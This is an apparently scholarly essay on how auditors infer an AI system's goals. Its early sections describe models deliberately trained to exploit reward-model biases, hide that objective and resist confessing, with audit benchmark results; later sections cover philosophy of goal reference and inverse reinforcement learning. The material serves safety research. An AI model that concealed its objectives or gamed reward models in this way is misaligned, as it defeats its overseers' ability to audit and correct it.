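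Training also leaves traces in a model's predictions. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ran the Llama replica and the original Llama on ordinary web text and listed the words that training had most consistently made more likely. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum", and pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Several of the top entries were variants of "AI", which hints at what the biases have in common. The comparison requires the earlier version of the model. Like a search of the training data, it mainly shows what the model was trained on, and a model that had read the documents without adopting any objective might produce a similar list.

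The features inside the network are evidence about the role factor. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues used one to find the features most active at the start of the replica's answers. One of the top 20 was also active wherever the replica acted on a bias, whether it was citing a population, adding a needless decimal place, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. The same feature also responded to the training documents.

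This suggests that one mechanism connects these behaviours. However, the feature already responded to chemistry, technology and machine learning in the original Llama, which might explain some of its activity. The result is also only a correlation. An engineer could suppress the feature and see whether chocolate, decimal places and film recommendations all became rarer. If they did, the behaviours would seem to depend on a shared state. If the behaviours were separate habits, they should mostly survive. The researchers knew the objective when they picked out this feature, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know the objective.

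A team like the fourth, which has only the model's answers to prompts, can establish that the model puts chocolate in the wrong recipes, measure how often it does so, and identify which topics or languages bring out its other odd behaviours. The team can describe many of these behaviours without guessing what they have in common, because nothing about chocolate or decimal places suggests reward models.

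Some prompts did get the model to reveal the connection. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples contained information about the biases. When they had it continue a text written in the third person about "the assistant", 11.4% did. Neither technique requires access to the model's weights, but users can't apply the first in an ordinary chat window. Both techniques almost always failed on the finished replica.

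A model's disclosures may concern its beliefs rather than its objective. An earlier version of the replica, which the researchers had not yet trained to keep quiet, told a user that its habits came from biases in the reward models used to train it, and that it followed no explicit rules, only patterns that had emerged from training. Sheshadri and colleagues take this answer to show that the model knew its objective. But the answer only explains where the habits came from, and a model could give the same explanation even if scoring well was not its reason for showing them.

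### How much interpretability tools added in later benchmarks

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later compared auditing tools in *AuditBench*, using 56 models that they had each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and could name ten candidate behaviours per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most effective added tool was a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

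The average effect of the five interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how well they had trained the model not to confess it:

| Behaviour planted with | Resistance to confessing | Effect of adding an interpretability tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| documents about the behaviour | weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| example conversations | weaker | +0.9 |
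| documents about the behaviour | stronger | −3.5 |
| example conversations | stronger | −3.8 |

A tool can lower the success rate by giving the investigator false leads. Steering models towards honesty, for example, often made them admit to faults they did not have, and success fell to 22.3%. Some gains on individual models were also much larger than the averages suggest. On one model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, although two prompt-only tools reached 15. That model had learned its behaviour from documents, as Marks and colleagues' model partly did, so their game may have been unusually favourable to interpretability tools.

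Other benchmarks also give mixed results:

- Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Interpretability tools consistently helped an auditor guess the secret, but it helped more to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model finish it.
- Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted decision rules in 720 small models, for instance about which cars to buy. When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input improved predictions of its decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit.
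- Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI predictor had to judge whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, and none of three tools for reading activations improved its predictions. The tools usually mentioned both the changed part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The study excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene might have approximated the experiment whose outcome it was meant to predict.

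So interpretability tools help in some settings, most clearly where training has left a concentrated trace, but make no difference or make results worse in others. A tool can also score low because the model doesn't reliably show its planted behaviour. *AuditBench* includes versions of its models built on a smaller network, Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models against this network as a control. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the control. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, which makes the model a poor stand-in for those that companies deploy.

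An auditor succeeds in these benchmarks by naming a behaviour or a secret, or by predicting what the model will do. The auditor seldom has to work out what the behaviour is for, which matters more in the case of the reward models.

### What the objective is about

Reward models are real, but these biases appear to be invented. Kocher and colleagues call them false beliefs that the researchers injected into the model. The documents credit the biases to an Oxford study that also seems to be fictional. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is therefore misleading when it describes them as known biases of reward models.

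If the model's objective is to score well with reward models, it seems closer to a goal about something real that the model has false beliefs about, such as baking a chocolate cake to please a neighbour who secretly hates chocolate, than to a goal about something that doesn't exist, such as finding the Fountain of Youth. The model presumably learned the term "reward model" partly from text about real ones, and a term can still refer to a thing when claims about that thing are false. In a similar example from Block, people can refer to a fig merchant as "Moses" even though the biblical stories about him are false.

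The objective could also be about the kind of reward model that the documents describe. In that case it might be about nothing real, and no score from an actual reward model would satisfy it. However, the classifier in the replication gave higher scores to answers that showed the biases, so the documents' claims were roughly true of the classifier used in this model's training, though false of reward models in general. If training history determines what the objective is about, it may be about that classifier, which no longer scores the model's answers.

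The model's internals could be the same under all three of these candidates. A fourth candidate, that the objective is only to show the listed behaviours, differs in its internal role. Putting chocolate in a salad dressing would satisfy that objective however any reward model scored it, so new information about reward models should not change what the model does.

### Telling the model about a new bias

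Marks and colleagues' model and the replica both took a test that uses this difference. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer some feature of an answer, such as bullet points or certain words. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer had the feature. In the control versions, the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. The candidate objectives predict different results:

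| Candidate objective | Held-out bias from the documents | New preference of reward models | New preference of a mathematician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| show the trained behaviours | no | no | no |
| show whatever the documents describe | yes | no | no |
| satisfy any preference the model reads about | yes | yes | yes |
| score well with reward models | yes | yes | no |

Over training, the gap between following reward models' preferences and following other people's grew by 11 percentage points in the original Haiku model, but only slightly in the Llama replica, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. The Haiku effect is modest, but it is evidence that the model's objective is related to reward models and goes beyond the list of behaviours. The Llama result could mean that the model learned to do what the documents describe, or that it aims at high scores but fails to apply a news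 article to its own situation. The evidence for a general objective is therefore stronger for the Haiku model, even though both models learned from the same documents.

The Haiku model might have learned a simpler rule, which is to adopt any feature that a text says "reward models prefer". An engineer could check this by replacing "reward models" with another description, such as "the program that grades the assistant's answers during training". A model that responded only to the original phrase would ignore the new description, while a model that aimed at the score should respond to both if it recognised that they meant the same thing.

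She could also correct the model's beliefs about the old biases, which would resemble contingency degradation in the animal experiments. For example, she could tell the model that the Oxford study was fabricated and that the reward model grading this conversation marks down unexpected chocolate. If the model then left chocolate out of its recipes, it had probably been using chocolate as a means to a score. If it kept adding it, it might want to do so for its own sake, but it might also trust its training documents over a single sentence in a prompt, or recognise the situation as a test.

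To find out whether the objective extends to real reward models, the engineer could name the one that Wang and colleagues studied and describe its actual preference for redundant spacing. If the model then added the spaces, it would be adapting to a real reward model, at least as she had described it. But the documents also describe reward models in general as having strange preferences, so a model whose objective was about the imagined kind might add the spaces too, because it took the real one for an example of that kind.

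## Two identical networks with different training histories

The language model trained on invented biases might have aimed to please real reward models, imaginary ones or the classifier that scored its answers, and its internals could have been the same in each case. In a thought experiment that isolates this kind of difference, two agents finish training with exactly the same weights, although one earned its reward by reaching coins and the other by reaching plastic counters that look like coins through its camera.

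### Building the pair

In this thought experiment, two wheeled robots each have a camera and a neural network that turns camera images into moves. The networks have the same layout and the same initial weights. Each robot trains in its own room. The rooms look alike, and each has a yellow disc in the same place on the floor. The coin robot's disc is a real coin, while the counter robot's is a plastic counter printed with a coin's design. The cameras' resolution is too low to show the difference.

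When a robot touches its disc, a detector in the floor checks the disc and sends a reward of 10. The coin robot's detector responds only to coins, and the counter robot's only to counters. Both training programs follow the same rule,

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, oₜ, aₜ, rₜ, ξₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, *o* for the camera image, *a* for the move, *r* for the reward and ξ for the random numbers that the program draws. Suppose that the weights, images and random numbers match at some step. Then both robots make the same move. Because the rooms match too, that move brings both robots the same reward and the same next image, and the rule gives both networks the same new weights. Everything matches at the first step, so it matches at the last.

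Real rooms would never match this closely. A video game could, if its program gave each disc a hidden label that affected the reward but not the picture. But it is less clear that a hidden label makes two discs different kinds of thing, so the robots are the better example. As in the Twin Earth case, the agents are internally identical and only their surroundings differ.

### What the tests cannot show

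A probe trained on the coin robot's activations will be just as accurate on the counter robot's. If an engineer patches or steers both networks in the same way, both robots will change course in the same way. If she puts a coin at one end of a corridor and a counter at the other, the robots will still make the same choice, because both receive the same images.

The result *e* of any such test depends on the weights W, the inputs *x* and any intervention *i* on the activations. Once these are fixed, the training history makes no difference:

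P(*e* | W, *x*, *i*, trained on coins) = P(*e* | W, *x*, *i*, trained on counters)

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for every result, so no number of tests can shift the odds between the two histories. In CoinRun the ratio was 1 on the training levels, but moving the coin changed it. Here, rearranging the rooms cannot change the ratio. If the robots' goals differ in reference, no test on the robots alone can show it.

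This is a problem for the simple view that internal methods reveal a goal's role and behavioural tests reveal its reference. As with the moved coin, an agent's responses to unfamiliar inputs are largely part of the goal's role. They support a claim about the goal's reference only when combined with a theory of what determines reference.

The robots' behaviour differs only if we count the contents of their rooms as part of it. One robot collects coins and the other collects counters, but if they swapped rooms, the coin robot would collect counters.

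The argument only covers the case where the two goals differ in reference. Someone who thinks goals have only narrow content will say there is no difference to detect. Among philosophers who accept a reference factor, the answer to whether the goals differ depends on what they think fixes reference.

### Causes and indicators

On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever triggers it. Both coins and counters would trigger the goal state in either network, so both networks have the same goal, which is about anything that is either a coin or a counter.

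Fodor's condition that a symbol's other causes must depend on the genuine one does not separate the robots either, just as it did not separate yellow lines from yellow gems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. Neither mineral's ability to trigger a thinker's symbol for jade depends one-sidedly on the other's, so the symbol means neither. By the same reasoning, neither robot's goal is specifically about coins or specifically about counters. This conclusion might be avoidable, because the condition, as the Encyclopedia words it, covers only things that *actually* trigger the state. The coin robot has never met a counter, so its goal might be about coins until it does.

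Dretske's early theory gives history a larger role. On this theory, a state indicates a coin if, given the background conditions, the probability of a coin is 1 whenever the state occurs. The state acquires its meaning during a learning period and keeps it afterwards. Listing what was in the two rooms would confirm that, in training, the coin robot's state occurred only with coins and the counter robot's only with counters, so on this theory their goals differ.

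Fodor's objection about the fox applies here too, since the coin robot might equally have learned *coin or counter*. The detector helps a little because, unlike in the gem case, it determines what would have earned a reward, whatever the designers wanted. But indication concerns only what is present when a state occurs, so the detector can help only if a theory gives reward a role in fixing content.

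### Selection by reward

Teleological theories make a state's content depend on what selection favoured that state for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents generally accept that two physical replicas can differ in what their states refer to. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, writes that the theories are controversial because they make present thoughts depend on history. Several versions allow selection through learning as well as evolution.

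Most of this literature concerns belief-like states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* point out, but David Papineau's teleological theory starts with desires. For Papineau, a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that led some past selection process to favour it. On this theory the two robots' goals clearly differ, because training favoured the coin robot's goal state for leading to coins and the counter robot's for leading to counters.

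Not every teleological theory implies this. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things and so gets fed. Both the look of the prey and its food value helped the frog's ancestors survive. On Ruth Millikan's theory, as on Papineau's, content depends on the benefit, so the frog's visual state is about frog food. On a rival version, the state is about the visible features, because selection cannot have favoured the visual system for responding to food value, which the system cannot detect. Similarly, the robots' cameras detect yellow discs, and only the floor detectors distinguish coins from counters. If the rival version applies to goals as well as to perception, the two goals are the same.

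Tying content to the benefit also has odd results. Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every dawn to look at red things, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state is about the absence of predators. But the kimu would happily walk into a crowd of predators if the predators were carrying a red flag, and Pietroski thinks it is more natural to say that the kimu want to see red.

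The default CoinRun agent raises a similar problem. If reward fixes reference and the agent has a goal state, its goal is the coin, even though it runs past it.

### What a training record has to contain

Both robots' reward logs show a reward of 10 at exactly the same steps, and their saved camera images are identical. The training data in the usual sense are therefore no more help to an auditor than the weights. To settle the matter, the auditor needs the specifications of the detectors or a record of what was on the floor. For a game agent, the equivalent is the program that runs the environment and issues the reward.

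Even with these documents, the goal could be about any of several links in the chain that led to each reward, and she has to choose among them. The robot touched a coin, which was a metal disc, which set off a detector. Dretske (1986) proposed that a state is about the distant object, rather than a nearer link, only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that object. A robot with one camera and frozen weights can't do this, so on that proposal its goal would have no definite object in the room. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a condition for having content at all.

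On teleological theories, it also matters where the weights came from. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file with exactly the robots' weights. A third robot running this file would drive up to discs just as reliably, but its states would be about nothing, because no selection had shaped them. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a chance duplicate of Davidson, raises the same problem, and many philosophers find it absurd that Swampman would have no beliefs or desires. An ordinary copy of the coin robot's weights, by contrast, contains those weights because they earned rewards in the coin robot's room, so it would presumably inherit the coin robot's reference.

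### Whyte's account of desire

Shojaeenejad explains that Whyte's account of simple desires avoids the Swampman problem because it defines what a desire is for by what *would* end it and reinforce the behaviour that led to that outcome, regardless of what has done so in the past. For example, a Swampman who had never sat down could still want to sit.

The account works differently for the robots than for animals because the robots' reinforcement machinery, a training program and a floor detector, is outside the network. An animal's is inside its body, so exact duplicates would share it. Once the robots' training has ended, nothing reinforces their behaviour, so on a strict reading neither robot has a simple desire for anything. If the engineer switched training back on, coins would reinforce the coin robot's behaviour and counters would reinforce the counter robot's. Their goals would then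 differ because of their *present* surroundings, and she could learn this by inspecting the detectors, without any record of the past.

Whyte adds that the right outcome must keep satisfying and reinforcing the desire however much the agent's perception improves, which excludes imitations such as the fake chocolate. With a sharper camera and more training in rooms with both kinds of disc, the coin robot would learn to ignore counters and the counter robot would learn to ignore coins. Whyte's condition therefore seems to distinguish the two robots' goals.

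Anandi Hattiangadi objects that deciding what counts as an improvement already requires assumptions about what the agent wants. Shojaeenejad adds that better perception might change a desire instead of revealing it. This second objection is especially strong here because the sharper camera separates the robots only with the help of further training. Training gave the robots their goals, so more training might create the difference it seems to reveal.

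For the robots, the nearest equivalent of Shojaeenejad's desires for sensations would be a desire for a certain camera image, which both robots would share.

### Externalism for AI systems

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply theories of reference to artificial systems. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's layers and weights, but these do not explain it. The bank then tells her that the designers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With a different training set, the same initial program might have estimated people's political affiliation instead.

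Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history. They want to adapt existing externalist theories, which they consider too closely modelled on human beings. If their approach extends from a network's outputs to its goals, the two robots have different goals, and the evidence is the record of what each robot dealt with in training. The robots test the idea more severely than SmartCredit does because their networks are identical. With SmartCredit, a different history would also have produced different weights, so one could suspect that the weights determine what the outputs are about.

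In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever go further and suggest that whatever fixes content for AI systems may differ from what fixes it for people. An AI system might also sort things into categories that no human word matches. *Coin* and *counter* might then both be the wrong words for what the robots pursue. A robot's category could include some coins, some counters and certain patches of reflected light, and the engineer could not learn this from the training record.

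### The best overall interpretation

Interpretationism starts from the agent as a whole. On this view, an agent has the beliefs and desires assigned to it by the interpretation that makes best sense of its actions in its circumstances. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that the interpreter may use any possible evidence. We would credit creatures with beliefs about ultraviolet colours even though we can't see those colours ourselves, and once we rely on optics to interpret them, we have no principled reason to exclude other evidence. An interpreter of the robots could therefore use their weights, rooms and entire training.

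She might say that the coin robot wants coins and believes there is one in front of it, and say the same about the counter robot and counters. Each robot would then have true beliefs and act sensibly on them. But she could also say that both want yellow discs. That is simpler, fits every move equally well and would remain true if the robots swapped rooms. David Lewis held that an interpretation should favour more natural properties, meaning those closer to the properties in physics. His criterion does not obviously favour coins over counters, since people invented both. Interpretationism therefore allows the robots' goals to differ but does not require it.

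The robots may also have no desires to interpret. Cappelen and Dever point out that the usual methods of interpretation need a subject with beliefs, desires or rational action, and they suspect that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires. They suggest that one could instead interpret a system through its relations to the people who made it and use it. The robots' goals might then differ simply because their makers wanted different things, and a document such as a purchase order could be better evidence of those goals than a probe of the network.

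### Moving the coin robot

Suppose someone now moves the coin robot to the counter robot's room and leaves it there. It carries on driving up to discs, and all the discs are counters. The theories disagree about whether its goal is still about coins:

| What fixes reference | When the coin robot's goal comes to be about counters |
| --- | --- |
| whatever would trigger the state | it always covered both |
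| what the state indicated during learning | not until training resumes |
| what recent selection favoured | once selection has favoured it for reaching counters |
| what would reinforce the behaviour | on arrival, if training is on |
| the best overall interpretation | gradually, if at all |

It is hard to say when a person's learning period ends. Fodor used this against Dretske, since a child who is still learning a word is already using it. The objection has less force for the robots, because the engineer knows the exact training step at which she froze their weights. It still applies to any system that keeps training while in use.

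Some philosophers hold that only *recent* selection determines a trait's function, so a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. On this view, the robot's goal could change from coins to counters without any change in its network. This could happen if the robot resumes training in its new room, where counters will earn it the reward that coins used to, and the network is already as good at reaching discs as it can be, so that training leaves its weights unchanged. Even with training off, the new owner might keep this robot and scrap others because it is good at collecting counters. If that counts as selection, it might also give the robot's goal state a new function.

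### Whether the difference matters for safety

One reply is that a difference no test on the robots can detect doesn't affect safety. Both robots respond to the same image with the same move, so if one would knock someone over on its way to a disc, the other would too.

This is correct while the weights stay frozen and the inputs stay the same. A sharper camera would not by itself make the robots behave differently, because identical networks would still respond identically to identical new images.

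A sharper camera does matter if training resumes, because the network can then learn to tell coins from counters. With their original detectors, the coin robot will learn to leave counters alone and the counter robot will learn to leave coins alone, so only the coin robot will suit an owner who wants coins. The sceptic can answer that this difference is due to the detectors and not to what the old goals were about, since swapping the detectors would swap the results. That seems right, but an engineer who had tested only the networks still wouldn't know which robot would suit the owner.

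The sceptic's answer works less well for an agent that can find out about its own past. Suppose the same training produces two agents that are more capable but again have identical weights, and each is disposed to look up what it was trained to collect and then pursue it. Neither has yet read its records. Tests would reveal this disposition and give the same results for both agents. But according to their records, one was trained to collect coins and the other to collect counters. Once the agents have read the records and can tell the objects apart, they will pursue different objects without further training. Like Block's narrow content, the weights determine only how the target depends on the agent's context. To predict which objects either agent will pursue, the engineer has to read the records too, or include them in the test.

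## What a finite set of tests can establish about a goal

An engineer who tests an agent sees what it does in some environments and wants to know what it would pursue in others. The mathematical theory of *inverse reinforcement learning* covers part of this problem. It provides ways to work out which rewards would make an agent's policy the best one.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Suppose an agent can be in *d* states, such as the squares of a maze, and *R* lists the reward for arriving at each. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that a policy π is optimal for *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

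(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ *R* ≥ 0

Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, P_a contains the probabilities under action *a*, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹*R* is the long-run value of each state. The inequality therefore requires the agent's chosen action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Infinitely many lists of rewards may satisfy it, and a list of zeros always does, because every policy is optimal if every reward is zero.

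Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. Under *representational unidentifiability*, two lists of rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment:

| State | Reward function A | Reward function B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

Subtracting 1 from each reward in A and dividing by 3 gives B. The two differ only in scale and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it doesn't matter that no test can separate them. Amin and Singh also count the all-zero list as a representational problem, since an agent with no preferences might do anything.

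Under *experimental unidentifiability*, two lists fit the behaviour in the environments tested but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square *x* and stays there. It may care only about *x*, or it may also care somewhat about another square, *y*. With invented numbers:

| Square | Reward function C | Reward function D |
| --- | --- | --- |
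| *x* | 1 | 1 |
| *y* | 0 | 0.3 |
| all others | 0 | 0 |

If γ is 0.8 and *y* is within 5 steps of *x*, the agent takes a shortest path to *x* under either function. The tester then builds a maze where *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11 steps away in another direction. An agent that reaches a square after *n* steps and stays there collects a total discounted reward of γⁿ*R*/(1 − γ). If it settles on *y*, then γ⁴*R*(*y*) must be at least γ¹¹*R*(*x*), so *R*(*y*) is at least γ⁷, or about 21%, of *R*(*x*). This rules out C. Whether the goal was the coin or the right-hand end of the level was experimentally unidentifiable in the same way until someone moved the coin.

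### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh prove that a tester who can build any environment from the given states needs very few experiments. She first finds the best state by pairing off the states and letting the agent choose, in each pair, between staying in one and moving to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same method finds the worst state.

She then offers a gamble in every remaining state. The agent can stay where it is, or go to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α, so the agent's choice shows whether its current state is worth more or less than that. By adjusting α, she halves her uncertainty about every state at once. The number of experiments grows only with log(*d*/ε), where ε is the error she accepts. For 1,000 states and an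 error of 0.01, she needs fewer than 30 experiments.

Real testers have less freedom. In a simulation, Amin and Singh let the tester change only the walls of a 10×10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After one maze, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 when the tester chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which also uses several tasks, notes that the ambiguity remains in a scheme where a person actively helps an agent learn the reward but both stay in one environment.

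The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, so the agent must know how each new environment works. If an agent ran to the coin's old position because of an out-of-date estimate, the algorithm would record the mistake as a preference. The tester also supplies the list of states, and if it has one entry for "touching a yellow disc", the algorithm will assign that entry a single reward, whether or not the agent distinguishes coins from counters.

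### Predicting an agent where nobody has tested it

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, allow the agent to be wrong about a new environment. Their agent chooses whatever its *world model*, a set of assumptions about what causes what, predicts will work best. They assume that the tester knows what the agent is maximising and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The tester does not know the rest of the agent's world model.

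In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The developers then consider using it for patients on a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two world models predict exactly the same results in training but disagree about the new patients:

| Chance of a good outcome | World model 1 | World model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
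| treatment 0, in training | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| treatment 1, in training | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| treatment 0, with the second drug | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| treatment 1, with the second drug | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0. Both systems have the same goal, and no record of their behaviour in training could distinguish them.

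Bellot and colleagues work out when a tester can rule a decision out. In this example, the smallest advantage that the system could expect from treatment *d* over treatment *d*\* is

P_d(*z*, good) + P_d\*(*z*, bad) − 1

where P_d(*z*, good) is the share of training patients who had the new blood pressure *z* and did well under *d*, and P_d\*(*z*, bad) is the share who had it and did badly under *d*\*. If this number is positive, the system will not choose *d*\*. Here it is −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −0.8 the other way round, so the tester can rule out neither. The number can be positive only if more than half of the training patients already had that blood pressure. In the default CoinRun training, the coin was never in the middle of a level, so a bound of this kind would take its lowest possible value, −1.

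Bellot and colleagues prove that a tester can never rule out any decision if the agent knows that something has changed but the tester has no information about how. Evidence from several environments narrows the range. They also consider an agent that has learned a substitute for the intended objective, as in goal misgeneralization. If at least 90% of the outcomes that are good by the designers' measure are also good by the agent's, the two bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. If the tester assumes no connection between the measures, both bounds fall to −1.

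These are worst-case results. An engineer who considers some world models more likely than others can still calculate odds, as in the Bayesian example with the moved coin, but her answer depends partly on her prior. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to missing information about the agent's internal mechanisms and show that even partial knowledge of the causal structure tightens the bounds.

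### A policy that people can read

If a policy is small enough, an engineer can read what the agent will do instead of inferring it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a method for training a policy that is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. In MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, each question is whether a certain object is at a certain position in the 3×3 squares the agent can see.

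The researchers trained one tree on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and patches of lava were always in the same places. The agent solved it consistently. When they read the tree, they found that the agent had learned only to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. Its rules would not take it around lava in a new place or to a goal elsewhere.

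When the goal and the lava were moved to random positions, the agent got stuck, as expected from the rules in its tree. Neural networks trained on the original grid failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen this by looking at their weights. After retraining with random positions, the agent solved the new grids, and its tree now contained rules for recognising the goal and walking into it.

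The tree gives the agent's response to every possible view, including views that never occur in the tests. To predict a whole run, the engineer still has to combine the tree's rules with a map. The rules are also evidence against attributing any goal state to the first agent, because following a wall and avoiding lava were enough to produce its successful runs.

This is not yet possible with large networks. The trees had about 50 nodes on average, while the cheese-maze network has millions of parameters, and researchers have only partly explained it. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, contrasts the path anyone can follow through a tree with the opaque workings of a neural network.

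An engineer could train a tree to imitate a network and read the tree instead, but the tree may behave differently from the network. In a game about landing a spacecraft, a network scored 241 on average and a tree made from such a network scored −150. The new method avoids this problem by training the tree directly, so the engineer reads the same policy that acts. But that tree scored only −57 in the same game, so it was considerably less skilled than the network, though easier to read.

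### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Inverse reinforcement learning asks which goal an agent has. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how far its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given goal *U*. They measure how much better one can predict the agent's choices by assuming that it pursues *U*, with some degree of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice between *k* actions, the measure is

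MEG = max_β E[log π_β(action)] − log(1/*k*)

where π_β is the prediction for an agent that pursues *U* with competence β. In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right, and one direction leads to cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its expected log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, unless the researcher adds a minus sign for behaviour that does worse than chance.

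The score stays the same if the researcher doubles every reward or adds a constant, so it avoids the representational problem but not the experimental one. On CoinRun's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" assign the same value to every run, so the agent scores as equally goal-directed towards both.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples challenge MacDermott and colleagues' measure directly. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so random wandering looks the same as the best possible search. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice is equally good for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole.

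Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure gives 0 in the first case. It should also give 0 in the second case if both directions have the same value, because the best prediction is then a random guess. A score of 0 seems right for both, since the mouse's movements provide no evidence either way.

The example with two mice raises a more serious difficulty. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the researcher has to model how each mouse reasons about the other's reasoning, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. This makes the measure less useful for agents that work with people or other agents.

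### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is the *granularity problem*. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese now rather than later. For any description of the goal, one can add a further condition and ask whether the mouse wants that too.

One reply is that two descriptions are different goals only if they would lead to different behaviour somewhere, in which case an experimenter can build an environment that separates them, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with green lines. Amin and Singh show that a few experiments can separate many candidates. But their result assumes a fixed list of states, and the granularity problem is about who chooses those states. A finite set of tests can choose among descriptions that use the listed states without showing that the list was fine enough.

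This does not make the measurement subjective. A train's speed also depends on the choice of reference frame, but people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, two engineers who agree on the candidate goals and the environments should get the same scores. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

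Their next example concerns methods that look inside the agent. A mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, so its goal is not fully encoded inside it. This counts against identifying a goal from internals alone, but there could still be a fact about what the goal is, because an engineer can also investigate the agent's surroundings and training history, as with the two robots.

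### Reading a task from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks required the network to separate two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained a linear and a non-linear classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither classifier performed better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

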